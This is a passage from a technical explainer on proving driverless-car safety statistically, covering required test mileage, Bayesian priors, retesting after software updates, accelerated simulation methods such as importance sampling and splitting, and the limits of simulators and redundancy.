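If λ equals *p*, the trials are independent and this reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When failures cluster, the same number of failures leaves longer failure-free runs, so the independence formula is too optimistic. Testers need about 6/*p* trials instead of 3/*p* if λ is 0.5, and 30/*p* if it is 0.9. Failures spread more evenly than under independence have the opposite effect, but it is negligible when failures are rare, and even with λ = 0 testers still need about 3/*p* trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports cases in which assuming independence made almost no difference and others in which the effect was too large to ignore.

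The test miles also have to be a random sample of the operational profile, the mix of conditions in real use. Suppose 5% of a robotaxi's miles are on rainy nights, when a fatal failure is 19 times as likely per mile. If the testers never drive on rainy nights, the failure rate during the test is 53% of the rate in service. Their 275 million miles without a death then support an upper limit of about 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, not 1.09. They can't calculate this correction without knowing how much more likely a fatal failure is on rainy nights. The result is too optimistic if the tests are easier than real use, and too cautious if they are harder. Developers can't match the profile exactly, because new roads and roadworks keep changing it.

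An update can make the software better or worse, so miles driven with the old version may understate or overstate the safety of the new one. Waymo's August 2025 update, after which some cars drove past school buses, shows that earlier miles can overstate it. Strictly, the count of miles restarts at zero with each version. A hundred cars that receive new software every month would drive 1.8 million miles with each version, less than 1% of the 275 million. Bayesian methods can carry over some of the earlier evidence, but only with further assumptions.

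The formula is too optimistic if testers miss failures. They are unlikely to overlook a death, but they can easily miss a car that brakes for no reason or passes a stopped school bus. If they notice only half of the failures, they need 6/*p* miles. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether each output is correct can take much longer than producing it. When a safety driver takes over, testers also have to decide what would have happened otherwise. Ignoring these cases overstates the car's safety, and counting each one as a crash understates it.

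Many minor crashes involving human drivers never reach the official statistics, so the benchmark crash rate is too low and the required test distance too long. With Kalra and Paddock's higher estimates of 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles, the failure-free distances fall to 2.9 million and 0.8 million miles, respectively.

### What driving can and cannot prove

The argument shows only that test-driving alone cannot prove, before release, that a driverless car kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock extend it to injuries, because a real car will not have a perfect record and its makers will usually want to show an improvement. They think test-driving could be used to compare only crash rates, and that this might take years.

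A larger fleet would finish the test sooner but would still have to drive the same total distance. Three thousand cars at the same pace would complete 275 million miles in five months. They would be driving on public roads, and if they were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die during the test. A test that large is hard to distinguish from a release. The evidence from fleets already in service is a separate question from what their makers could prove before releasing them.

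The argument is not evidence that a car is dangerous. Driving can reveal danger much sooner than it can prove safety. If a new car killed three people in separate crashes in its first 10 million miles, the other 265 million would be unnecessary, because a car as safe as human drivers would have about a one in 5,000 chance of doing that badly.

Some systems avoid this problem because engineers can test them much faster than they run in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Flight control and driving software handles many inputs a second, so engineers can't test it much faster than it runs in service.

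Engineers can also count a more frequent event that sometimes leads to harm. ISO 21448 allows this for emergency braking systems, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. If one false braking in 50 ends in a collision, the acceptable rate of false braking is 50 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the required failure-free distance is 50 times shorter. To justify the shorter distance, engineers must know how often false braking leads to a collision, which varies with the traffic behind the car and may vary with the system itself. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed this and other proposals for reducing test distances, including simulation and redundant parts. They found that several could help but none could fully replace driving on real roads.

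## Does earlier evidence reduce the testing needed, and does it survive a software update?

The failure-free formula requires 275 million miles without a death, regardless of any earlier evidence. The maker may already have run years of simulations, tested the emergency brake separately and driven an earlier version for millions of miles. Bayesian statistics can take such evidence into account. Before the test, an assessor, who may work for the maker or a regulator, estimates how likely various failure rates are. These estimates are called the prior, and the assessor updates them using the test results.

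### Updating a belief about the failure rate

Suppose an assessor considers only two possibilities: the car is exactly as safe as human drivers, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or it is 100 times as safe. The assessor gives each a probability of 50%. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. The safer car would have a 98.9% chance of doing this, and the other a 33.6% chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the car is the safer one is now

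0.5 × 0.989 / (0.5 × 0.989 + 0.5 × 0.336) = 75%.

The same test would move an assessor who started at 90% to 96%, and one who started at 10% to 25%.

Even priors meant to express ignorance lead to different amounts of required test driving. A flat prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, and it leads back to about 275 million miles for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers. The Jeffreys prior, also standard, puts more weight on rates near zero and leads to 176 million. The difference of 99 million miles comes entirely from the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify less driving. They recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for turning expert knowledge or data from earlier cars into a better one.

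### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can rarely defend a complete prior, but they may have good reasons for a few partial beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. Zhao and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in 2019, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to new software versions and new cities.

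The assessor states a target death rate *ε*, the probability *θ* that the car already meets it, and a minimum rate for any car, since a tyre can always burst. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

If the test produces no deaths, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the whole probability *θ* on the target itself, because any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so raise the confidence. It puts the rest just above *p*, the highest acceptable rate, because that is the unacceptable rate that is hardest to rule out. The assessor with two possibilities was therefore already using a worst-case prior. After *n* miles without a death,

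confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives the distance. In the table, the claim is always that the car is no worse than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues published the first and last figures, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Belief before the test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% sure that the death rate is a hundredth of the human rate | 69 million |
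| 90% sure that it is a tenth of the human rate | 76 million |
| 90% sure that it is 20% below the human rate | 343 million |
| 50% sure that it is a hundredth of the human rate | 273 million |
| 10% sure that it is a hundredth of the human rate | 476 million |

The classical figure of 275 million miles is not strictly comparable, because only Bayesian confidence is a probability about this particular car, but regulators might use either kind of confidence to make the same decision. The Bayesian method saves three-quarters of the driving if the assessor is almost convinced beforehand that the car is far better than it needs to be. It requires more driving than the classical test if the assessor is doubtful, or if the target is so close to the human rate that a clean record hardly distinguishes the two. No amount of driving supports a claim that the car is better than its target, because the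 assessor stated no belief about rates below the target.

A death during the test changes the result drastically. With the same 90% belief, the formula then requires 1.56 billion miles, compared with 435 million for a classical test that allows one death. The worst-case prior now puts the 90% at the lowest death rate the formula allows, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is less safe. Raising this lower limit to one death in 10¹² miles reduces the requirement to 0.92 billion miles, although nobody can measure either rate.

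The gap widens with more deaths. After 43 deaths, supporting a rate 20% below the human one takes 79 billion miles with the method and 6.4 billion with a flat prior. Zhao and colleagues also list a classical figure of 5 billion miles, but that is the distance needed to show that a car with this rate is no worse than human drivers, which is an easier claim to support.

The saving therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on the verification of simple safety monitors that contain no learned components, and on how often similar systems turned out to be as safe as their makers believed. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong such assessments can be, even after thorough and costly checks.

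### Other ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten proposals, including Bayesian statistics, and rated each on whether engineers can calculate the saving in testing, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing before it can be used, and how much engineers need to know about the system's inner workings. They based the ratings on their own judgement and did not measure an overall saving.

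They consider it especially worthwhile to study the events that lead up to a failure. Suppose a car is allowed to brake for no reason at most once in a million miles. Showing this directly takes 3 million miles without a false braking. Each false braking starts with a false prediction of a collision. If false predictions occur every 1,000 miles, engineers need to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of them leads to braking, which takes about 3,000 false predictions without any braking. Collecting that many on the road also takes 3 million miles, so splitting the problem this way doesn't reduce the driving needed.

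Engineers can reduce road testing by running the new software on sensor data recorded by earlier cars. This lets them collect the 3,000 false predictions without driving, so they need road tests only to measure how often such predictions occur. They must also show that the false predictions on the old data resemble those on the road, but Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for doing that.

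Another proposal is to measure how close a car comes to colliding and extrapolate to actual collisions. Studies that did this for ordinary driving got results consistent with accident statistics, from much less driving than a failure-free test would need. But the estimates depended heavily on the measure of closeness.

### Testing again after a repair

Strictly, the count of miles restarts with each new version of the software. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that even this rule can be too lenient.

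One example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers had to show with 99% confidence that it would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, which takes 4,602 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure. If it failed, they would repair it and repeat the test. But a system that fails once in 1,000 emergencies has a 1% chance of passing each time, so with enough attempts it will pass even if the repairs achieve nothing.

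Littlewood and Wright instead start from a flat prior and keep all the results. One failure raises the required total to 6,635 emergencies. Software that fails in the 1,000th emergency must then handle another 5,635 without failure, more than in the first test, but software that fails in the 4,602nd needs only 2,033 more.

They consider a shorter second test undesirable for safety-critical software and prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, for example a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 emergencies. The first test is again 4,602 emergencies long, but one failure raises the total to 9,229, so the second test is at least 4,627 emergencies long, however late in the first test the failure came.

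Both rules assume that the repair does not make the system worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a repair could introduce a new fault that makes the system arbitrarily worse, and they leave that problem unsolved.

### Believing that the new version is no worse

Zhao and colleagues account for this risk with the assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that its death rate was a hundredth of the human rate. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, they can combine both versions' miles, and the new version needs no further driving to support the same claim. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million.

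The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed in total because the assessor had a 90% belief about the old version's own death rate, but has only compared the new version with the old one. In the worst case, the 20% doubt means that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is only as safe as human drivers. Safe miles by the old version are no evidence against that case, and can even make it more likely. By the same formula, 10 billion safe miles by the old version would raise the new version's requirement from 170 million to about 258 million.

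Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect by assuming a stronger belief, that the new version is probably no worse whatever the old version's failure rate is. More safe driving by the old version then never reduces confidence in the new one, but guaranteed confidence still has a ceiling. If the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, guaranteed confidence approaches 90% as the old version accumulates safe miles, and reaching 95% takes another 69 million safe miles by the new version.

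The stronger belief is reasonable when the only change is an extra, independent safety monitor, which should prevent some failures and cause hardly any. It is much harder to justify for a retrained network. Before August 2025, Waymo could have had good reasons to think that its new prediction software was no worse than the old, but the update led cars to pass stopped school buses. Keeping the same monitor is not enough to justify the belief either, because how well it works depends on which dangerous situations the rest of the software gets into, as Zhao and colleagues note. A monitor that catches nine in ten of the old network's dangerous errors may catch a smaller share of the new one's.

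### "Proven in use"

Engineers also carry evidence over when they put existing software into a new product. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, includes a statistical method for such "proven in use" claims. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical case. A client has logs of 100 million failure-free hours of an operating system and wants to use it where a dangerous failure may occur at most once in 10 million hours. The method requires only 30 million such failure-free hours for 95% confidence.

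Ladkin and Littlewood object that the number is meaningless unless the formula's assumptions hold strictly, and that inputs merely "similar" to the past ones are not enough. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old product but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will occasionally fail despite its record. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

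At one point Ladkin and Littlewood go further and suggest that exactly the same inputs would have to recur, a condition no car could meet. The statistical argument requires only that the old and new inputs come from the same distribution, but even that is hard to show for a camera on a public road.

The level of detail in the logs matters too. For example, a monitor might either let the car proceed or make it brake. If its log records four failures in 50,000 decisions but not their type, they may be needless stops or missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to be cautious. Recording the type is not simple, because once the car has braked, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened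 if it had not.

### Confidence for a limited period

A more modest approach predicts only the near future. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how long a fleet can keep operating before the risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. They start with the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault, and assume the worst about its failure rate if it has one.

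Suppose that probability is 92% and the fleet has operated for some time without a mishap. The worst case for predicting the next period, if it is five times as long, is a faulty system that had about a 70% chance of getting through the first period. The probability of no mishap in the next period is then

(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7⁶) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7) = 95%.

A fleet of constant size that has run safely for a year can therefore run for five more at a 5% risk. If the fleet has grown steadily from zero and keeps doing so, it will do the same amount of driving in about a year and a half. The permitted period gets longer as safe operation accumulates, so a regulator can let a fleet grow in stages.

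The method no longer applies after a single mishap, because the system then certainly has a fault. It also assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may hold for simple machines in mines or factories, but not for a car with learned components on public roads, where even an acceptably safe model will eventually have accidents. For such cars, they offer an approximation that applies only to the first stage of testing. In their example, it covers about 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres a month.

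### Why retraining can break what worked

A toy pedestrian detector shows why repairing a learned component is risky. It scores each object from 0 to 1 on how upright it looks and how much it looks like wheels. It reports a pedestrian if the upright score minus 0.8 times the wheel score is above 0.5. It misses people pushing bicycles, so its makers retrain it, which changes the 0.8 to 0.3.

| Object | Upright | Wheels | Old score | New score |
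|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman pushing a bicycle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 (missed) | 0.7 (found) |
| Signpost with a bicycle chained to it | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 (correctly ignored) | 0.6 (false pedestrian) |

The car now detects the woman but also brakes for the signpost. A real network has far more weights and can learn other features that distinguish the two. But it uses the same weights for many kinds of object, so training it on one kind can change its output for others. Engineers cannot tell from the weights which kinds are affected.

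A retrained network may make fewer errors overall but still fail on images the old one classified correctly. If the old network made 1,000 errors on 100,000 test images and the new one makes 900, retraining may have corrected 100 errors and caused none, or corrected 600 and caused 500. Engineers have to compare the two versions image by image to tell which happened.

### Choosing regression tests

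Regression tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work. In a hand-written program, engineers can often find the functions that depend on the changed code and rerun only the tests that involve them. Retraining may change every weight in a model, so they can't rule out tests this way. They can rerun the model on all the stored images because that is quick, but they have to choose which of the slower tests of the whole car to repeat.

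Engineers can retest past failures with variations in speed, lighting and position, since a network may have learned little beyond the recorded case. They can also run the old and new versions on recorded drives and test the situations in which their outputs differ. A random sample of ordinary driving helps find problems that nobody suspected. The sample has to be new each time, because tests are no longer independent evidence once developers have repeatedly adjusted the network to pass them.

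Even if the new version shows no new failures in 10,000 randomly chosen encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of new failures is about three in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would have about 30 new failures a day.

Engineers can use recorded drives to apply some of the evidence from the old version to the new one. The new version can fail in a given mile only if the old one would have failed there too or if the two behave differently there. Its failure rate is therefore at most the old rate plus the rate of dangerous differences. Showing that such differences would cause fewer deaths than human drivers do takes 275 million recorded miles. Engineers can replay the same recordings after each update, as long as nobody has used them for training or tuning.

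According to Betschinske and colleagues, replaying recordings is common in the industry, and a validated replay can spare developers a new road test for each software change during development. Replay does not cover new hardware, since a camera with a different resolution or position would have recorded different images. The other drivers in a recording also do not react to what the new software version does.

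### Evidence ages

Old test results lose value even when the software stays the same, because traffic changes. Betschinske and colleagues warn that older recordings may be less relevant to a new car. Bishop and colleagues expect the growing number of driverless cars to change traffic, possibly making it safer. Moving to another city raises the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues apply the formula they use for software updates. If an assessor is only 80% sure that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one, the assessor again needs 170 million miles there.

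When only the mix of familiar conditions changes, as when the robotaxi moved to a rainier city, engineers can measure the new mix and reweight their old results. They cannot do this for a new condition. Suppose a car drives 275 million miles without a death before electric scooters become common. Scooters then appear on 1% of its miles, and a fatal failure is 100 times as likely on those miles as on the others. This almost doubles the car's death rate, and reweighting the earlier miles could not have predicted the increase.

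## Can simulation replace testing in the real world?

If a manufacturer cannot test a self-driving car for 275 million miles on public roads before release, it can simulate those miles without endangering anyone. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the simulator generates traffic, weather and road layouts at random, in the proportions expected in real use, and the manufacturer counts the crashes.

It is expensive when failures are rare. If the car crashes with probability *r* in each run, *n* runs produce about *nr* crashes, and chance makes that number vary by about √(*nr*). The relative error of the estimated crash rate is therefore about

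1 / √(*nr*).

Estimating a crash rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 simulated crashes, which means 100 million runs if the car crashes once in a million. Even then, the estimate has about a one in three chance of being off by more than 10%. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues simulated about 3,500 laps of a small test town in 936 hours on several large cloud servers. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

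### Sampling dangerous situations more often

Nearly all of those runs would be uneventful. Importance sampling replaces many of them with dangerous ones and then corrects for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate is

(1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight of the run.

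Suppose a truck ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car hits it in 1% of those cases. The crash rate is one in a million. Testers make the truck brake hard in half of their runs, so each of these runs has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs the truck brakes hard about 10,000 times and the car crashes about 100 times. The estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶.

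This is the right answer, and its relative error is again about 10% because it is based on about 100 crashes. The testers have done one five-thousandth of the work. Researchers were using the method for driverless cars by 2016, for example in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*.

### When the sampling misses a danger

Suppose the same car also crashes in one of every 500,000 encounters in which the truck brakes gently, perhaps because low sun hides the truck. Gentle braking is so common that these crashes raise the true rate to three in a million. But the 10,000 runs with gentle braking have only a 2% chance of including such a crash. If they don't include one, the testers report a rate of about one in a million, with a stated error of 10%, when the true rate is three times as high.

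If the test does produce a crash with gentle braking, that crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in a million. The average estimate over many repetitions of the whole test is right, but a single test almost never gives the right answer.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a disturbance that causes a failure if it is too strong in either direction, as a crosswind might. If testers sample around only one direction, the estimate usually settles near the probability of failures in that direction, and the calculated error looks acceptable. The paper's method trains a neural network to overestimate the region of failures, so that the result is an upper limit. The network is certain to include every failure only if making the inputs more extreme never turns a failure into a success.

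Testers usually choose the dangerous situations with a surrogate, a simple model of how the car under test is likely to react. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car in simulated overtaking. With this surrogate, the accelerated test did not reproduce the crash rate from plain simulation.

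Combining three surrogates with different driving styles solved the problem. For three cars, the combination needed 27 to 36 times fewer runs than plain simulation, and adjusting the mix for each car raised the reduction to 43 to 46 times. One car then needed 2.8 million runs instead of 123 million. The researchers could recognise the wrong estimate only because they had also done the slow test, which would be impractical for a maker whose cars fail much more rarely.

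Importance sampling is also harder to use for long scenarios. Botev and Kroese (2008) warn that it becomes unstable when a problem has many random variables. If testers alter the other drivers' behaviour at 200 successive moments, the weight of a run is the product of 200 ratios. That weight is about 190 million if every ratio is 1.1 and less than one billionth if every ratio is 0.9, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

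### Reaching a crash in stages

Splitting methods estimate the probability of a rare event through a chain of less rare ones, and they need no weights. Suppose a car comes within two seconds of a collision in 1% of encounters. In 1% of those it comes within one second, and in 1% of those it crashes. The crash rate is then 0.01³, or one in a million encounters.

Testers simulate 10,000 encounters and save the simulator's state in the 100 or so that reach the two-second mark. They continue each saved state 100 times, with new random behaviour by the other drivers, and do the same at the one-second mark. After 30,000 partial runs, the estimate has a relative error of about 17%, or more if continuations of the same state tend to end the same way. Plain simulation would need 34 million runs for the same precision.

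Splitting can also miss a danger. Suppose that in one in 10,000 encounters that reach the two-second mark, the car's detector never finds a pedestrian ahead, and the car always hits that pedestrian. These crashes double the true crash rate, but the 100 saved states have only a 1% chance of including such an encounter. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting, like importance sampling, can underestimate a failure rate without any sign of trouble.

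### Finding failures without measuring their rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Developers often want to find failures to repair them, which they can do without knowing how often the failures occur.

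Finding any failure is too easy to be of much use, since a simulated oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure. Their program chooses the disturbances in each run, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. It scores a sequence that ends in failure by

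Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability of disturbance *x*ₜ when the simulation is in state *s*ₜ. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best score belongs to the most probable failure. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each score −6.9, for example, and beat a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001, which scores −9.2. The program uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to steer later runs towards sequences that scored well.

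The researchers applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system the FAA was developing to warn pilots of collisions. They looked for encounters in which aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, a threshold given in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020). The program controlled only the starting values of the random number generator, so it did not need access to the simulator's inner workings. Another version ran ACAS X alongside the older system, TCAS, and looked for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Developers could compare two versions of a retrained network in the same way.

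A search for failures in simulation does not give a failure rate, whether it finds none or many. Three million random runs without a failure support an upper limit of one failure per million runs, because each run is an independent sample of simulated use. In a search, the program chooses each run based on earlier ones, so all three million may be variations of a harmless situation. If the search finds 500 failures, they may all be versions of something that happens once in a billion miles.

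The same caution applies to the percentages that some search studies report. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in scenarios based on real Chinese crashes, and the search covered 84% of the safety-critical ones. That figure measures how thorough the search was, not how often Apollo would crash.

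Testers can also search for failures first and use the results to estimate the failure probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model that predicts where a system will fail, uses it to choose the next tests, and then estimates that probability by importance sampling. The paper applies the method to a neural network that finds runways, to supplement the evidence for FAA certification. If the model predicts no failures in a region that contains some, the estimate can be too low, for the same reason as in the truck example.

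### Virtual drivers that provoke crashes

The best-known result on speeding up testing is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Feng, Sun and colleagues trained virtual drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around a driverless car. The car was real and drove on an urban and a highway test track in Michigan, while the surrounding traffic was simulated (Michigan Engineering, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, 2023).

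Training such drivers is difficult because crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that a network gets hardly any useful feedback. The researchers removed the uneventful stretches and trained only on the critical moments. Liu and Feng (2022) prove in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* that removing data that contribute nothing on average to the quantity being estimated leaves its expected value unchanged and cannot increase its variance. The researchers still weighted each run by how likely it was in normal traffic. They reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary simulated traffic.

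A follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains how the virtual traffic works. At each moment, the program multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make by the chance that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. Only the vehicle with the highest total drives more dangerously than normal. The others drive naturally, so their ratios stay at 1 and the weights are less likely to become extreme.

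The researchers used this traffic to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. They estimated that it crashes once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The test also exposed specific faults. For example, at a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

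Accelerated testing is hardly necessary for a car that crashes so often, because plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The result therefore does not show how well the method would measure the crash rate of a car as safe as human drivers. The program also used a model of human driving to predict which manoeuvres would cause a crash. If a driverless car fails in situations that people handle easily, the test may rarely create those situations, as happened with the overcautious surrogate.

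In a separate test of chosen scenarios, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk and in none where someone crossed at one. The researchers deliberately included many high-risk cases, so the 79% is not an estimate of the collision rate on the road, but developers can use it to decide which situations to investigate.

### From near misses to crashes

Engineers can also record near misses, on the road or in a simulator, and extrapolate to crashes. Extreme value theory provides a formula for this. For many kinds of data, the share of values above a high threshold that exceed it by more than *y* is approximately

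(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*),

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape of the tail. When *ξ* is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*).

Suppose a fleet records 1,000 encounters a year in which one of its cars and another road user pass through the same spot less than a second apart. A crash occurs when the gap is zero, one second below that threshold, so *y* is 1. If *σ* is 0.2 seconds, the expected number of crashes depends on *ξ* as follows.

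| Shape *ξ* | Crashes per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

Engineers have to estimate *σ* and *ξ* from the near misses. If the best estimate in this example is *ξ* = 0, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 4 to 12 crashes a year.

The formula assumes a high enough threshold, independent encounters and unchanging conditions. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the approach on right-angle collisions at 12 American intersections with traffic lights. At seven of the 12, the estimate fell within the range that crash records supported. The short observation period made the estimates very uncertain.

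The approach also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. That is plausible for human drivers who misjudge a gap, but a driverless car may have many near misses because it brakes late, and crash because it fails to detect a pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, make this objection to counting how often a safety driver has to take over. They expect the relation between near-accidents and accidents to break down in the difficult, rare cases.

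### Errors that more runs do not remove

Running more simulations doesn't correct errors in the simulator. Suppose the truck brakes hard in three of every 10,000 real encounters, but the simulator's makers set the frequency at one in 10,000. The estimated rate of crashes from hard braking will then be about a third of the true rate. Running 100 times as many simulations would cut the relative sampling error from 10% to 1%, but the estimate would still be about a third of the true rate, and the testers would be more confident in it.

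Errors in simulated sensors affect the result in the same way. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users instead of simulating its cameras and lidar. Their crash rate therefore leaves out every crash that a perception error would cause, including crashes like the one that killed the woman in Tempe.

Traffic behaviour is harder to check. Liu and colleagues made the human drivers in their simulator occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the simulated crashes matched the real ones. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data, which shows that the adjustment worked. Predicting the crash rate of a different town without readjusting anything would be a stronger test.

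Even a simulator that predicts human crashes well may be wrong about a driverless car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself. They imagine a simulator that predicts a driving program's accident rate to within one in a billion. The developers then change the program, and the new version has a one in 100 million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, because the old program never provoked it.

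A simulator that is valid for one version is not guaranteed to be valid for the next, although this does not mean that it is usually wrong. The problem matters less for frequent events, which developers can soon check on the road, than for fatal crashes, which they cannot check quickly.

Learned world models may make simulators more realistic. These are networks trained on recordings to generate what happens next, sometimes as camera images. Liu and colleagues suggest adding sensor simulation with products such as NVIDIA's Cosmos. They think world models could also help imitate human drivers over longer periods, but call for more research.

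A world model is itself a learned component that needs validation. It might generate a convincing snowy street after training on very little snow, and testers cannot tell from the picture quality whether the cars in it skid as real ones would. If a maker trains the world model and the driving software on recordings from the same fleet, the same rare events may be missing from the training data for both.

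### Measuring the gap

Testers can run the same scenario in a simulator and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this with a real driverless car and a dummy pedestrian in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Of the test cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. A simulator this accurate helps testers choose which cases to try on a track, but an error rate of one in 15 among apparently safe cases is far too high to support a claim of one failure in a million.

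Paired tests can also put an upper limit on the real failure rate. As in the comparison of two software versions, the real rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of dangerous differences. Showing that such differences are rarer than deaths in human driving would take 275 million miles of real driving, so for deaths this method does not reduce the real driving needed.

Correcting simulation with real data works better for common events. Suppose a car brakes hard in 2% of real encounters. A sample of 1,000 encounters gives that rate with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Testers can instead estimate the rate from a million simulated runs and correct it by the average difference between simulated and real outcomes in the 1,000 real encounters. If the simulator gets the outcome wrong in only 0.5% of encounters, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points, which would otherwise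 take almost 4,000 real encounters. The correction also removes the simulator's average error.

If a failure occurs once in a million encounters, 1,000 real encounters will almost certainly include no example of it. Testers then could not tell whether the failure rate in simulation was correct or ten times too low.

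## Can redundant components make a very low failure rate provable?

Testers may never observe a failure that occurs once in a million encounters, but they can measure more frequent ones. Engineers can build a system from redundant components, which do the same job in parallel, so that it fails only when several fail at once. They might then calculate the rate of simultaneous failures from each component's failure rate, without observing a simultaneous failure.

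### Multiplying small probabilities

Suppose three versions of a program run in parallel, and the system uses the answer that at least two of them give. Each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, a failure of one version makes the others no more likely to fail on the same input. There are three pairs of versions, so two versions fail together on about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

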